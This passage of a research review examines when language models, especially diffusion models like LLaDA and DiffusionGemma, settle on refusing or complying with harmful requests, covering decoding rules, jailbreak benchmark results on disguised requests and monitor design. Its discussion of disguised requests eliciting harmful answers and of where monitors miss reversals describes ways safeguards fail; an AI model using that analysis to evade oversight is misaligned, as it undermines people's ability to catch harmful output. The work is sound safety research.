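Lee and colleagues measured another form of persistence in LLaDA, at tokens the sampler had already accepted. They identified tokens whose activations pointed toward harm more strongly than is usual for harmless text, then checked how many stayed above that threshold. In runs that ended in a harmful answer, 80 percent did after 32 more steps and 72 percent after 96. In runs that ended safely, the figures were 64 and 60 percent, so a harm signal can persist at individual tokens even when the final answer is safe.

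That harm signal was weak in the early steps and grew stronger later, but refusal words appeared early. The findings are compatible because an answer that is still mostly blank contains little harmful text for the model to represent.

### A decoding rule that accepts refusals sooner

Wang and colleagues used these findings to design a decoding rule, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, that requires no further training. It works alongside the usual sampler during the first eight steps and checks the first eight positions for blanks that the sampler is not about to fill. A blank qualifies if it meets three conditions:

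- Its refusal mass is at or above the threshold for that model.
- Its refusal mass exceeds its compliance mass, the total probability of ten words typical of compliant answers, by at least 0.001.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most probable words there.

If a blank qualifies for three consecutive steps, the sampler accepts the most probable refusal word at that position. It can do this at most twice per answer, and not before step 3.

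The researchers tested the rule on the two earlier benchmarks and on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Requests | LLaDA, usual decoding | LLaDA, with the rule | Dream, usual decoding | Dream, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT, disguised | 8.63 | 6.71 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
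| JailbreakBench | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| JailbreakBench, disguised | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 5.25 |
| HarmBench, disguised | 40.50 | 34.00 | 26.50 | 12.75 |

The rule reduced harmful answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was LLaDA on the original StrongREJECT requests, where the rate rose from 1.28 to 1.60 percent, which is one more harmful answer out of 313 requests. The clearest reductions were on HarmBench, where the rule roughly halved Dream's rate of harmful answers. LLaDA still gave harmful answers to about a third of the disguised HarmBench requests.

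Two people also reviewed LLaDA's answers to the disguised JailbreakBench requests. They found more harmful answers than the automatic judge did, but the rule also lowered their counts, from 14 to 7 percent and from 12 to 8 percent.

It is less clear that the rule works because of persistence. On the disguised JailbreakBench requests, LLaDA's rate was 7 percent when a blank had to qualify for one step, 8 percent for two steps, 6 percent for three and 5 percent for four. With 100 requests, these settings differ by no more than three answers.

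Another result suggests that differences of this size may be noise. When Wang and colleagues limited the rule to the first two steps, harmful answers fell from 8 to 5 percent. Under the procedure they describe, the rule could never act in this case, because a blank must qualify for three consecutive steps. Either they changed another setting too, or LLaDA's rate of harmful answers can vary by three percentage points without the rule acting.

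More seriously, the researchers did not test whether the rule makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. They checked general ability with math problems and news classification, where accuracy fell by at most 0.5 percentage points, but few of those prompts would make refusal words likely.

The low threshold could cause over-refusal. Suppose that LLaDA, answering a borderline request, gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.90 at some position, refusal words a total of 0.008 and compliance words 0.002. If one of the refusal words is in the top ten and this lasts for three steps, the sampler will accept a refusal word that the model gave a probability of less than 1 percent. The experiments with inserted text suggest that one such word could sometimes turn the whole answer into a refusal.

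Other groups have checked more directly whether their methods cause models to refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on 500 harmless requests, although these were not designed to sound dangerous. Lee and colleagues tested their method on XSTest, a benchmark built to detect excessive refusal. No one has run a similar test on the early-commitment rule, so some of its gains could come from making models refuse more often in general.

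### What a forced word can prove

LLaDA's chat version almost always refuses the original StrongREJECT requests without intervention, so an observer could predict the outcome before step 1. That outcome could still be changed, since placing a complying sentence at the front led to harmful answers 93.9 percent of the time.

Inserting text before the first step can't show when a model would otherwise have committed to refusing or complying. One model might commit to refusing as it processes the request, while another might not commit until step 20. Inserting a complying sentence into the blank answer could make both comply, because each has learned to produce text that fits what is already there. The experiment measures how strongly early text influences the outcome.

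Trying the same intervention at successive steps is more informative. If it works at step 2 and fails at step 32, the outcome has become resistant to it in between. The single-word and steering experiments both suggest that this happens early in LLaDA, although a whole sentence might still work where one word fails. The outcome may also become resistant because the sampler has filled in most of the answer, without a separate point at which the model commits to refusing or complying.

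None of these experiments estimates $q$. Researchers could do so by resampling LLaDA's answers after 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, on requests the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. If $q$ began near 0.5 and locked by step 8, the model would have committed during the first few steps rather than while the answer was still blank.

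## Diffusion models that can revise accepted text

A masked diffusion model keeps every word it accepts, so it can switch between refusing and complying only through the remaining blanks. DiffusionGemma can also replace accepted words, but this doesn't raise the limit on reversals, because the averaging argument behind that limit applies to any model. Of the runs that reach a refusal probability $q$ of 0.95, at most about 5 percent can later fall to 0.05 or below. Replacing words could still keep the outcome uncertain for longer and make the words on the canvas a less reliable guide to how the answer will end.

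### What carries over from one step to the next

On each pass, DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts the most certain candidate tokens, within an entropy budget of 0.1, and puts random tokens everywhere else. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes two other steps that affect how an answer can change. Before drawing candidates, the sampler sharpens the model's predictions with a temperature that falls steadily from 0.8 toward 0.4. On the next pass, the model receives a summary of these sharpened predictions, along with the prompt and the current canvas.

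A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between the model's probabilities. If the model assigns 70% to "cannot" and 30% to "can", the sampler draws from a split of 74 to 26 on the first pass. At a temperature of 0.4, the split would be 89 to 11. Most canvases never reach that temperature, because the sampler stops after about 12 passes on average, when the temperature is still around 0.7.

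The summary carries information about a word the sampler has rejected into the next pass. For each position, the model averages the embeddings of the possible tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them in the model), weighted by their probabilities, and passes the result through a small network. Suppose the model gives "cannot" a 60% probability and "can" 40% at one position, but the sampler rejects the prediction and puts "lamp" there. On the next pass, the model receives a blend of "cannot" and "can" along with the "lamp" on the canvas.

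Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested how much of this summary the model needs. Keeping only the tokens with a probability of at least 0.03 at each position did not lower its scores on coding, math and science tests. A token with a probability of 0.10 would survive that cut, so the model could still lean somewhat toward refusal even when no refusal word is on the canvas. To estimate $q$ by resampling, researchers therefore have to save the summary and the step number along with the canvas.

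### How often the sampler withdraws an acceptance

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, 2026) recorded which positions DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted on each pass. They used 20 prompts in each of six categories, including math, code, factual questions and open-ended instructions, and ran each prompt five times. They describe DiffusionGemma as a masked model whose withdrawn positions return to a mask, but the model's technical report states that it uses uniform diffusion, so these positions receive random tokens. This difference does not affect the validity of the counts.

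Over the 600 generations, the sampler withdrew an acceptance 4,524 times, an average of 7.5 times per generation. The median was only 2, and 220 generations had no withdrawals, so a minority of generations produced most of the total. Even the average is small compared with the length of many answers. Open-ended answers, for example, took about 17 rounds of acceptance with about 13 new tokens in each, or roughly 200 tokens in total.

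A withdrawn acceptance also does not always change the word, because the same word may come back on the next pass. The sampler can swap one accepted word for another in a single pass, but the count leaves this out because the position stays accepted.

The budget can make the sampler withdraw a word even when that word's entropy has not changed. Suppose a position has an entropy of 0.03 and the positions with lower entropy total 0.09. The sampler accepts the position because 0.09 is within the budget of 0.1. On the next pass, another position's entropy falls from 1.2 to 0.02, which raises the total to 0.11. The sampler now rejects the first position, although the model's predictions have become more certain overall.

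The model accepts most tokens in a few large groups. Short factual answers took 3.3 rounds on average, and the mean number of tokens accepted per round ranged from 6 to 26 across categories. Except in structured data, the model tended to accept tokens from left to right, though far from strictly. The opening of a refusal would therefore usually settle fairly early, though other parts of the answer might settle first.

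The model was usually very confident in the words the sampler accepted, with average entropies between 0.002 and 0.012. If only two words are possible, an entropy of 0.01 means one of them has a probability of about 99.9 percent. This confidence helped predict which math answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.75, but it predicted which factual answers were correct no better than guessing.

### Answers that change as the explanation appears

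In one example, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 3, its predictions were split about equally between one-digit and two-digit answers, and 12 was the most probable two-digit answer. At step 4, its top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the endpoints, and changed its answer to 8, which it predicted with much more confidence.

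The researchers call 9 incorrect, but that depends on whether "between 400 and 800" includes 400. The squares of 21 through 28 make eight, and including 400, the square of 20, makes nine. The example shows the model replacing an early answer with one that fits its later reasoning, but not necessarily correcting a mistake.

The technical report gives two examples in which the model's first answer was wrong. In one, its top prediction for an arithmetic problem went from −1 to −15 and then to the correct −25. The other is closer to a decision to refuse or comply, because the answer is either yes or no. A frog has to cross a 25-foot pond in 5-foot hops, but the lily pad at 20 feet always sends it back to 5 feet. When asked whether the frog could reach the far side, DiffusionGemma first favored "Yes", then changed to "No" and finished in six steps. The autoregressive Gemma 4 began with "Yes" and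 then explained why the crossing was impossible.

DiffusionGemma can revise accepted text because it predicts every position again on each pass, using the text on both sides. Later text can then count as evidence against an earlier answer. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of "Yes" over "No", and explanatory words then appear that are 20 times as likely after "No" as after "Yes". The odds become 20 to 3 in favor of "No", a probability of about 87 percent.

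The word already at the position is evidence too, and it can be much stronger. In the first stage of training, the model learns to undo random replacements. If a share $\kappa$ of the tokens is intact and the rest come at random from a vocabulary of size $V$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{"Yes" on canvas} \mid \text{original is "Yes"})}{P(\text{"Yes" on canvas} \mid \text{original is "No"})} = 1 + \frac{\kappa V}{1-\kappa}$$

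DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so this ratio is about 262,000 when half the canvas is intact. Random noise almost never produces a wrong word that happens to fit, so an ideal model trained only on such noise would almost never assign a low probability to a plausible word. DiffusionGemma may do so more often because its second stage of training uses its own denoising attempts, which contain more plausible errors. The sampler also helps by replacing uncertain words with random ones, which removes the evidence those words provided and lets the model choose again.

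Correction can also fail. Engels and colleagues saw cases in which the model settled on an answer before finishing its reasoning and then had difficulty changing it. This was common when a different answer would have shifted every later word by one place. They suggest that the model may need to stay uncertain about the answer until the reasoning settles. If so, a compliant draft would be much harder to turn into some refusals than others. Changing "can" to "cannot" may take a single replacement, but turning the opening of a recipe into an apology means rewriting almost everything after it.

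The answer's length would usually have to change too, and DiffusionGemma predicts length very early. When Engels and colleagues asked it for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the first pass already predicted padding (the filler after the end of an answer) for every position beyond 55, and the final answer had 50 tokens. Since refusals are often short, an early change in predicted length could be an easy-to-compute sign that the model is moving toward a refusal, although compliant answers can be short too.

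### What these examples leave open

These cases show the model's most probable word at each step, so they don't establish that the sampler had accepted the first answer. The early 9 had only moderate confidence, so the sampler would probably have rejected it and put a random token there. A masked model could make the same change while the position was still blank.

One run also can't show that the likely outcome reversed. If 95 of 100 continuations from the "Yes" stage of the frog puzzle would have ended in "No", then "No" was already very likely to be the final answer while the top prediction was still "Yes", and only the model's draft changed.

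How often such revisions happen is also unknown, and Engels and colleagues list it as an open question. They have indirect evidence that most early predictions resemble the final text. On 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they looked at every token with a probability above 0.03. Even in the first steps, more than 85 percent of these tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position.

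That result doesn't rule out changes of stance, because many common words appear in both refusals and helpful answers. "Can" and "cannot" might also count as similar, since the test accepts any of a word's 50 nearest neighbors among the embeddings. Engels and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes holds two whole sequences with quite different meanings at once, which could include a refusal and an answer, but they found no convincing evidence that it does.

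### Adding revision to masked models

Developers can let a masked model change accepted text through remasking or revision. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines remasking as returning a token to a blank so that the model can generate it again, and revision as overwriting the token directly. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) describes a model that learns to remask. It gives each of its own tokens a confidence score, and the sampler blanks the tokens with low scores so that the model can fill them in again with more context.

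In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SCDD on text corrupted with both blanks and random words. Like LLaDA, SCDD starts from blanks, but it can directly overwrite a filled word at any later step. The researchers compared it with three alternatives at about the scale of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The table gives each model's generative perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is to another language model (lower is better).

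| Model | How it changes an accepted token | Perplexity with 32 steps | Perplexity with 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Cannot | 169.9 | 88.5 |
| MDLM with a remasking sampler | Remasks it | 166.3 | 68.3 |
| GIDD | Remasks or overwrites it | 82.1 | 63.8 |
| SCDD | Overwrites it | 74.5 | 55.7 |

Remasking barely helped with 32 steps but helped considerably with 1,024. One likely reason is that correcting a word takes two steps, one to blank it and another to refill it. SCDD also revised more often than GIDD, making about 0.7 changes per position over a whole generation, compared to GIDD's 0.4.

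To check that these changes were useful, the researchers replaced between 5 and 50 words of clean text with random ones and ran SCDD for one step. SCDD changed almost every corrupted word and restored 64 to 69 percent exactly. This is good evidence that the model can repair random damage. A compliant opening in what should be a refusal is a harder case because it reads as normal text.

The timing of SCDD's corrections depends on how it was trained. A version trained with random words most common in heavily corrupted text made nearly 40 percent of its corrections in the first 200 of 512 steps. When the random words were most common in lightly corrupted text, most corrections came in the last 100 steps. A late burst of revisions may therefore reflect the training schedule rather than how hard the request was.

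Lee and colleagues used remasking to make answers safer. After LLaDA or Dream generates the first block, a small classifier checks the model's activations. If it detects an unsafe answer, the sampler masks the whole block and part of the prompt, and the model generates the block again while being steered toward safety. On JailbreakBench, this cut the average success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 41.4 to 22.7 percent for LLaDA, but only from 18.5 to 17.3 percent for Dream.

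The full method also steers the first attempt, so those figures don't isolate the effect of remasking. Any reversal it causes also depends on an added classifier, so the method shows that an answer can be reopened but not that a model would reconsider it on its own.

### Whether refusals reverse

Researchers have measured how often DiffusionGemma's sampler withdraws tokens, but no published study appears to have measured how often the model switches between refusing and complying on ordinary requests. Asaria and colleagues used six prompt categories, none designed to produce refusals, and the detailed cases of self-correction involve puzzles and arithmetic.

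The closest descriptions come from safety research on other diffusion models. *GPO-V* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text, and distinguishes two kinds of refusal. Immediate refusals are the most common, according to the paper. In progressive refusals, early agreement gives way to refusal, as refusal words start with low confidence and become more probable during denoising. The model may not have committed to either outcome before settling on refusal, in which case this would not be a reversal.

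Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, tested a safety method on both masked and uniform diffusion models. At each step, the method finds positions where the activations are closer to those of harmful text than safe text, and shifts the predictions there away from a set of unsafe examples. It can act on every position in a uniform model, but only on blanks in a masked one. The tests measure the safety of the finished text, so they can't show whether an answer changed from complying to refusing during generation.

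There is also some evidence that repeated refinement suppresses unsafe text even without such a method, although not reliably. Even if the drafts look safer and safer, the average $q$ over many runs stays the same.

DiffusionGemma might still differ from masked models in how long an early word matters. Wang and colleagues found that accepting a refusal word in the first few steps could make LLaDA's and Dream's answers safer, but DiffusionGemma's sampler could remove the same word on the next pass. To measure how much rewriting weakens early commitment, researchers could force a refusal word onto the canvas once and compare the results with those from a version of the sampler that never removes it.

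Measuring $q$ directly would take little compute. Suppose a canvas takes 12 passes and researchers generate 100 continuations from the start and another 100 after each of the first 11 passes. That requires about 7,800 passes, which would take less than two minutes per request at the speed that the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives for a single H100 chip. Borderline requests would be the most informative, with thinking mode off so that the model usually chooses between refusing and complying within the first canvas.

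With thinking mode on, the model can revise less of what it has written, because each canvas of reasoning is permanent once finished. In Google DeepMind's speed comparison, the model generated about 4,000 tokens per problem in this mode, or roughly 16 canvases. Those problems were demanding, and reasoning about a refusal may be much shorter.

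## How far the drift-diffusion account fits refusals

No published study appears to have fitted a drift-diffusion model, or any other model of accumulating evidence, to a language model's refusals, so the comparison depends on experiments designed for other purposes. Most parts of the psychological model have a plausible counterpart in text generation. The accumulating evidence is the hardest part to match, because almost none of it comes from outside the language model.

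### Matching the parts

| Part of the model | Counterpart in a language model | What could stand for it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The leaning at the end of the prompt | $q_0$, estimated from many complete answers |
| Drift | The steady pull of the request | Average change per step in refusal mass, or in the refusal rate when the model has to answer at once |
| Noise | Random sampling of tokens | The spread between runs on the same prompt |
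| Bound | Locking, or acceptance of the deciding words | The first step at which $q$ is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95 |
| Decision time | Generation before that point | Sentences, tokens or denoising steps |
| Late evidence | Text the model has just written | The change in $q$ when researchers rewrite that text |

The model's first visible word does not reliably indicate the drift-diffusion starting point. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues found that the deep layers suppress refusal words at the start of the reasoning even when the model later refuses.

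Reasoning length is a rough proxy for decision time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for longer on questions that people more often got wrong, even after controlling for question type and another model's preferences between answers. But models keep writing after the outcome is fixed, so reasoning length overstates decision time.

Drift is harder to measure because $q$ has no predictable trend, but this doesn't rule out a drift-diffusion process. In the earlier example, with a drift of 0.5 and bounds at $\pm 1$, the chance of finishing at the upper bound is 46 percent when the total $x$ is at $-0.5$, 73 percent at 0 and 90 percent at $+0.5$. The total rises on average, but this chance does not, because it already includes the effect of the drift. The refusal probability $q$ corresponds to the chance of reaching a bound, and $x$ would have to be a hidden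 quantity underlying it.

A wandering $q$ is no evidence of accumulation either, since random sampling can produce one without it.

### Four predictions

| Prediction | For refusals | For other decisions by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harder requests settle later | Untested | Supported |
| Reversals are likelier after a weak first leaning | Untested | Untested |
| Reversals correct more errors than they cause | Untested, with indirect evidence against | Some support |
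| A shorter step budget costs accuracy | Contradicted in reasoning models, untested in diffusion models | Supported |

Harder requests should settle later because their drift is weaker and takes longer to reach a bound. With bounds at $\pm 1$ and a start at zero, the mean decision time is 0.48 when the drift is 2 and 1.00 when there is no drift. As expected, *Reasoning Theater* found that answers to easy factual and scientific questions were predictable early, while answers to hard ones became predictable only gradually. For refusals, neither Yamaguchi and colleagues nor Ri and colleagues compared the timing on easy and hard requests. A proper test would also have to separate difficulty from the starting point, because a request with a $q_0$ of 0.97 is locked before the walk begins, whatever the drift.

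The prediction about weak first leanings cannot fail if researchers measure the leaning with $q$, because the averaging rule guarantees that far more runs fall to 0.05 or below from a $q$ of 0.70 (30 to 32 percent) than from 0.95 (about 5 percent). An informative test needs a separate measure of the leaning, such as refusal mass at an early step. Wang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They found that the average refusal mass at blank positions near the front was higher throughout the early and middle steps in answers that ended safely than in answers that ended badly. This is only a hint, because they grouped the answers by how they ended.

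Reversals should correct more errors than they cause because the drift favors the right answer, but a model that starts with a leaning complicates this. Suppose the walk starts halfway to the compliance bound, with harmful requests pulling it toward refusal and harmless ones toward compliance. The other settings are the same as in the earlier example of reversals (0.4 time units of late evidence and a change bound 0.5 beyond zero).

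| Requests | First choice is right | Errors corrected per 10,000 | Correct answers spoiled per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 46% | 196 | 37 |
| Harmless | 90% | 37 | 72 |

Most reversals end in refusal, whether the request is harmful or harmless. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, reversals correct more errors than they cause, but they make the answers to harmless requests worse. An accumulation model can therefore produce a one-sided shift like those Ri and colleagues found when they switched reasoning on, as long as the shift goes against the initial leaning.

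In Qwen3-8B, reasoning seems to have had the opposite effect, making the model more compliant with harmful prompts. With reasoning on, it complied with 87 percent of them. Reasoning changed the majority outcome on at most 30 percent of prompts, so the model probably complied with more than half of them without it. One explanation is that a request can favor the wrong response. Experimenters make moving dots favor the correct answer on average, but 2,000 of the 2,500 harmful prompts in this study came from a collection of disguised requests, which may favor compliance. The comparison is also indirect, because the runs with and without reasoning were separate and cannot show a reversal within a single run.

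Evidence that revisions are useful is better outside refusals. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) describes an experiment in which DiffusionGemma could not change a token after first accepting it. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points across three random seeds, so the revisions it normally makes help on balance. Many of them may change details without changing the model's overall conclusion.

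A shorter budget should reduce accuracy because the choice depends on less evidence. With a drift of 0.5 and no bounds, a person who follows the sign of $x$ is right 62 percent of the time after 0.4 units, 69 percent after 1 and 84 percent after 4. If reasoning about refusals worked this way, cutting it short would increase both harmful compliance and needless refusal. When Ri and colleagues cut chains of thought short, one kind of error generally became more common as the other became rarer. The same pattern appeared, with Phi-4-Reasoning as the only mild exception, when they compared reasoning on and off using a more lenient measure that counted any shift in the refusal rate in the right direction.

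### Where the comparison breaks down

Each sentence a model writes changes the odds of a refusal by an exact amount. If $y$ is the next sentence, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}} = \log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} + \log\frac{P(y \mid s_t,\ \text{refusal})}{P(y \mid s_t,\ \text{compliance})}$$

Suppose the refusal probability $q$ is 0.5 and the model writes a sentence that is 19 times as common in runs that end in refusal as in runs that end in compliance. Then $q$ rises to 0.95. This change looks just like an update to the running total in Wald's test.

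The resemblance between refusals and drift-diffusion is misleading because the evidence that accumulates is different. In the moving-dots task, each glimpse gives the viewer evidence of the dots' true direction. A sentence sampled by a model is evidence of where the text is heading, but it may add no evidence about whether the request is harmful. A long run of such sentences can make a refusal certain without making it more likely to be right, which would explain why extra reasoning has done so little for accuracy.

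Reasoning can still add something, since the model might work out what the user is asking for in a disguised request or recall a rule it had not yet applied. This resembles calculation or a memory search more than watching dots, and Resulaj and colleagues doubted that their model would cover changes of mind based on memory. In a diffusion model that answers without written reasoning, each denoising step reads the same prompt again, so successive readings are far from independent.

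A model's words also influence what it writes next, whereas the dots move the same way whatever the person thinks. In the distilled Llama model that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, one sampled opening sentence could determine whether it refused or complied. In drift-diffusion terms, a random step would have changed the drift.

Timing is a more practical problem. People decide when to respond, but the user of a masked diffusion model usually sets the number of steps in advance, so researchers would have to find the decision time by resampling. DiffusionGemma stops by itself, but only when the whole canvas has settled. It could therefore keep adjusting an answer's wording after the choice to refuse or comply was fixed.

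On many requests, the model may have little evidence left to accumulate once it has read the prompt. Safety training can weaken the early signal of its decision without making the reasoning more useful. Ri and colleagues found that training on reasoning written by other models lowered the AUROC of their first-token probe by 0.11, while the number of changes in stance that affected the answer stayed about the same. Training on a model's own reasoning preserved the early signal and made those changes rarer.

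### Two rival accounts

The model might instead decide before it reasons, then write a justification. This fits the many changes of stance that have no effect on the answer. It also fits the tool-use study by Esakkiraja and colleagues, in which steered models often invented reasons for their altered choice. But steering also made the models deliberate for longer, which is odd if the reasoning only justifies a decision already made. In a drift-diffusion model, a pull against the starting point would produce this delay. The strongest evidence against the idea that the model decides first is that different chains of thought for the same prompt can reliably lead to opposite outcomes.

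The other rival is a self-reinforcing process with two stable ends, like the attractor networks in psychology. A small change to the drift-diffusion equation describes it:

$$dx = (v + kx)\,dt + s\,dW$$

When $k$ is zero, this is the ordinary model. When $k$ is positive, a lead toward either outcome pushes the run further toward that outcome. With $v = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, a run that falls below $-0.5$ will on average keep moving toward compliance, even though the request favors refusal. This account fits the single decisive sentences in the distilled Llama model and LLaDA's dependence on tokens accepted in the first few steps.

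A sudden change in $q$ does not by itself establish self-reinforcement. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) presents a mathematical theory that covers both autoregressive and diffusion models. The theory treats possible outputs as a mixture of kinds, such as safe and unsafe, and is used to calculate how much of a finished answer one can delete before regenerating it produces the other kind. It shows that the change can happen within a narrow "critical window" under very general conditions. One sentence that is far more common in one kind of answer than the other would be enough to produce a sudden change.

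Researchers could distinguish the accounts by making a small change to the reasoning and following its effect on $x$, or on the best available proxy. If the model decided before it started reasoning, the change should have no effect. In an ordinary drift-diffusion process, the resulting shift in $x$ should stay the same size until $x$ reaches a bound. In a self-reinforcing process, the shift should grow by a factor of $e^{kt}$ over a time $t$, so a $k$ of 0.1 per sentence would multiply it by about 2.7 after ten sentences.

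*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) suggests another test. It recorded models' confidence in a first answer and whether they changed it on the next turn, with that answer either shown to the model or hidden from it. If a model's own words strengthen its commitment to a decision, hiding them should make reversals more common.

For now, the early-decision account fits clear requests best, and self-reinforcement fits the distilled Llama model on requests where its reasoning matters. GPT-OSS-20B settled gradually on similar requests, which makes it the best candidate for accumulation, though the average could also look gradual if individual runs changed suddenly at different points.

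### Accumulation models already applied to language models

The closest existing fit concerns a guessing game. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people and language models had four buttons, one of which produced red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. Players tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the biased one. An ideal player would name it correctly in 67.8 percent of games, and people did so in about 61 percent.

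The researchers fitted a model in which each new result adds to a running memory. One parameter sets whether that memory is perfect, favours recent results or favours early ones. With extended reasoning, the language models accumulated evidence more like people do. Extended reasoning also reduced the losses from poor final inference by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Activations in GPT-OSS-20B also tracked the fitted quantities from round to round.

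This is good evidence that language models can accumulate evidence when someone supplies it. It is less informative about refusals because the results came from outside the model. The experimenters also set the number of rounds, so there was no decision time to fit.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a drift-diffusion equation to activations at the ends of sentences, using about 40,000 transitions from eight models. A version that switched between four regimes, each with its own drift and noise, explained 68 percent of the variance in the next state, against 51 percent for a single linear rule. The equation has no decision bounds, and they did not fit it to predict final answers. It describes activations in a way that more naturally suggests several stable regions than one walk between two bounds.

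Thinker-DDM, an older system introduced in *Rethinking Human-like Translation Strategy* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2024), borrows drift-diffusion terms for engineering. It decides when to stop generating alternative translations by adding up differences in estimated quality until the total crosses one of two bounds, which shrink after every attempt. "Drift" here means an initial preference between two translation programs, which psychologists would call a starting point. The system doesn't test whether language models accumulate evidence by themselves.

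### A fit that could fail

Refusal rates alone cannot test the drift-diffusion model. If harmful and harmless requests pull equally hard in opposite directions from the same starting point $x_0$, then

$$\frac{\text{refusal rate, harmful}}{\text{refusal rate, harmless}} = e^{2v(a-x_0)}, \qquad \frac{\text{compliance rate, harmless}}{\text{compliance rate, harmful}} = e^{2v(a+x_0)}$$

Two observed rates determine two unknowns, $va$ and $x_0/a$, so the drift-diffusion model fits perfectly whenever the language model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones. The table applies the fit to the rates Ri and colleagues report and adds what the fitted values imply about timing.

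| Model | Refused, harmful | Refused, harmless | Implied starting point | Time to settle on refusal, relative to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 6.0% | 82% of the way to compliance | 5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% | 21.2% | 50% of the way to compliance | 2.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% | 38.5% | 9% of the way to compliance | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% | 44.9% | 20% of the way to refusal | 0.8 |

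The ratios in the last column are predictions that measurements could disprove. Qwen3-8B should take nearly six times as long to settle on refusing as on complying, while GPT-OSS-20B should refuse slightly faster than it complies. Each ratio should also be the same for harmful and harmless requests. These predictions assume that all requests in a set are equally clear, which is certainly false, so a serious fit would let the drift vary. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) gives a standard version in which the drift is normally distributed across trials.

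The data would have to include decision times. For one model, researchers could take 100 borderline prompts, generate ten runs of each, and estimate $q$ at ten points per run. Using 60 continuations at each point, enough to identify a locked state, would require 600,000 continuations. The drift-diffusion parameters would be the starting point, drift, bound and non-decision time, as in *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026). That paper also describes letting the drift differ between conditions while the other parameters stay fixed. Making a request's purpose clearer should change only the drift, while a general instruction to be cautious, placed before the request, should change mainly the starting point. If both changes altered every parameter, the parameters would not mean what their names suggest.

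Researchers should also compare the drift-diffusion model with three competitors on prompts held back from the fitting: a model that draws the outcome at the end of the prompt, a self-reinforcing walk with $k$ above zero, and a single sudden change at a random sentence. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that applied accumulation models to people's behavior in traffic. They found that most never tested the model on new data, and that accumulation models did not consistently beat the alternatives. For refusals, the drift-diffusion account would fail if a competitor predicted the held-back decision times better, or if the estimate of $k$ were clearly above zero.

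## What commitment timing means for monitoring

Developers can use findings about timing without knowing which account of how the model decides is right. Many run monitors, which check a model's inputs, outputs or activations and, when something looks harmful, can stop the answer or send the case to a person. Checking early can stop a harmful answer before the model writes any of it, while checking later can take account of a reversal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

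### Reading early or late

Stopping an answer early also saves computation, but not much when harm is rare. If 1 in 1,000 requests leads to a harmful answer of ordinary length, stopping every one of those answers at the first token saves about 0.1 percent of total computation. Preventing harm is the better reason to check answers early, because many chat services show users each word as the model writes it, and an alarm at the end may come after the user has read the answer.

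Even a perfect probe at the end of the prompt can only measure the refusal probability at that point. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, with a refusal probability of 0.97 for 950 of them and 0.10 for the other 50. On average, the model gives 28.5 harmful answers in the larger group and 45 in the smaller one. A monitor that stops watching whenever refusal looks nearly certain would miss 39 percent of the harmful answers, even though all its readings were correct. Any one near-certain refusal is unlikely to be reversed, but the reversals can add up when there are many such refusals.

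In a reasoning model, the last token before the answer is a good compromise between early and accurate monitoring. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that almost no uncertainty about GPT-OSS-20B's outcome remained once its reasoning was complete, and the user has seen none of the answer at that point. The refusal cliff is another reason to wait until the reasoning ends, because a probe in the middle of it can give a high refusal score in a run that ends in compliance. Waiting works less well if the service shows users the reasoning, which can itself contain harmful details.

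Diffusion makes it more practical to read a model's activations late in generation. DiffusionGemma finishes a canvas of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, so a provider could read them on the last pass and still withhold the whole canvas.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests ends in harmful compliance, and a probe detects 90 percent of these cases but raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful answers but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct. Taking two readings can help, depending on how the monitor combines them and how often both are wrong on the same request.

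| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful answers caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Both of two independent readings | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Both of two correlated readings | 86 | 2,498 | 3.3% |
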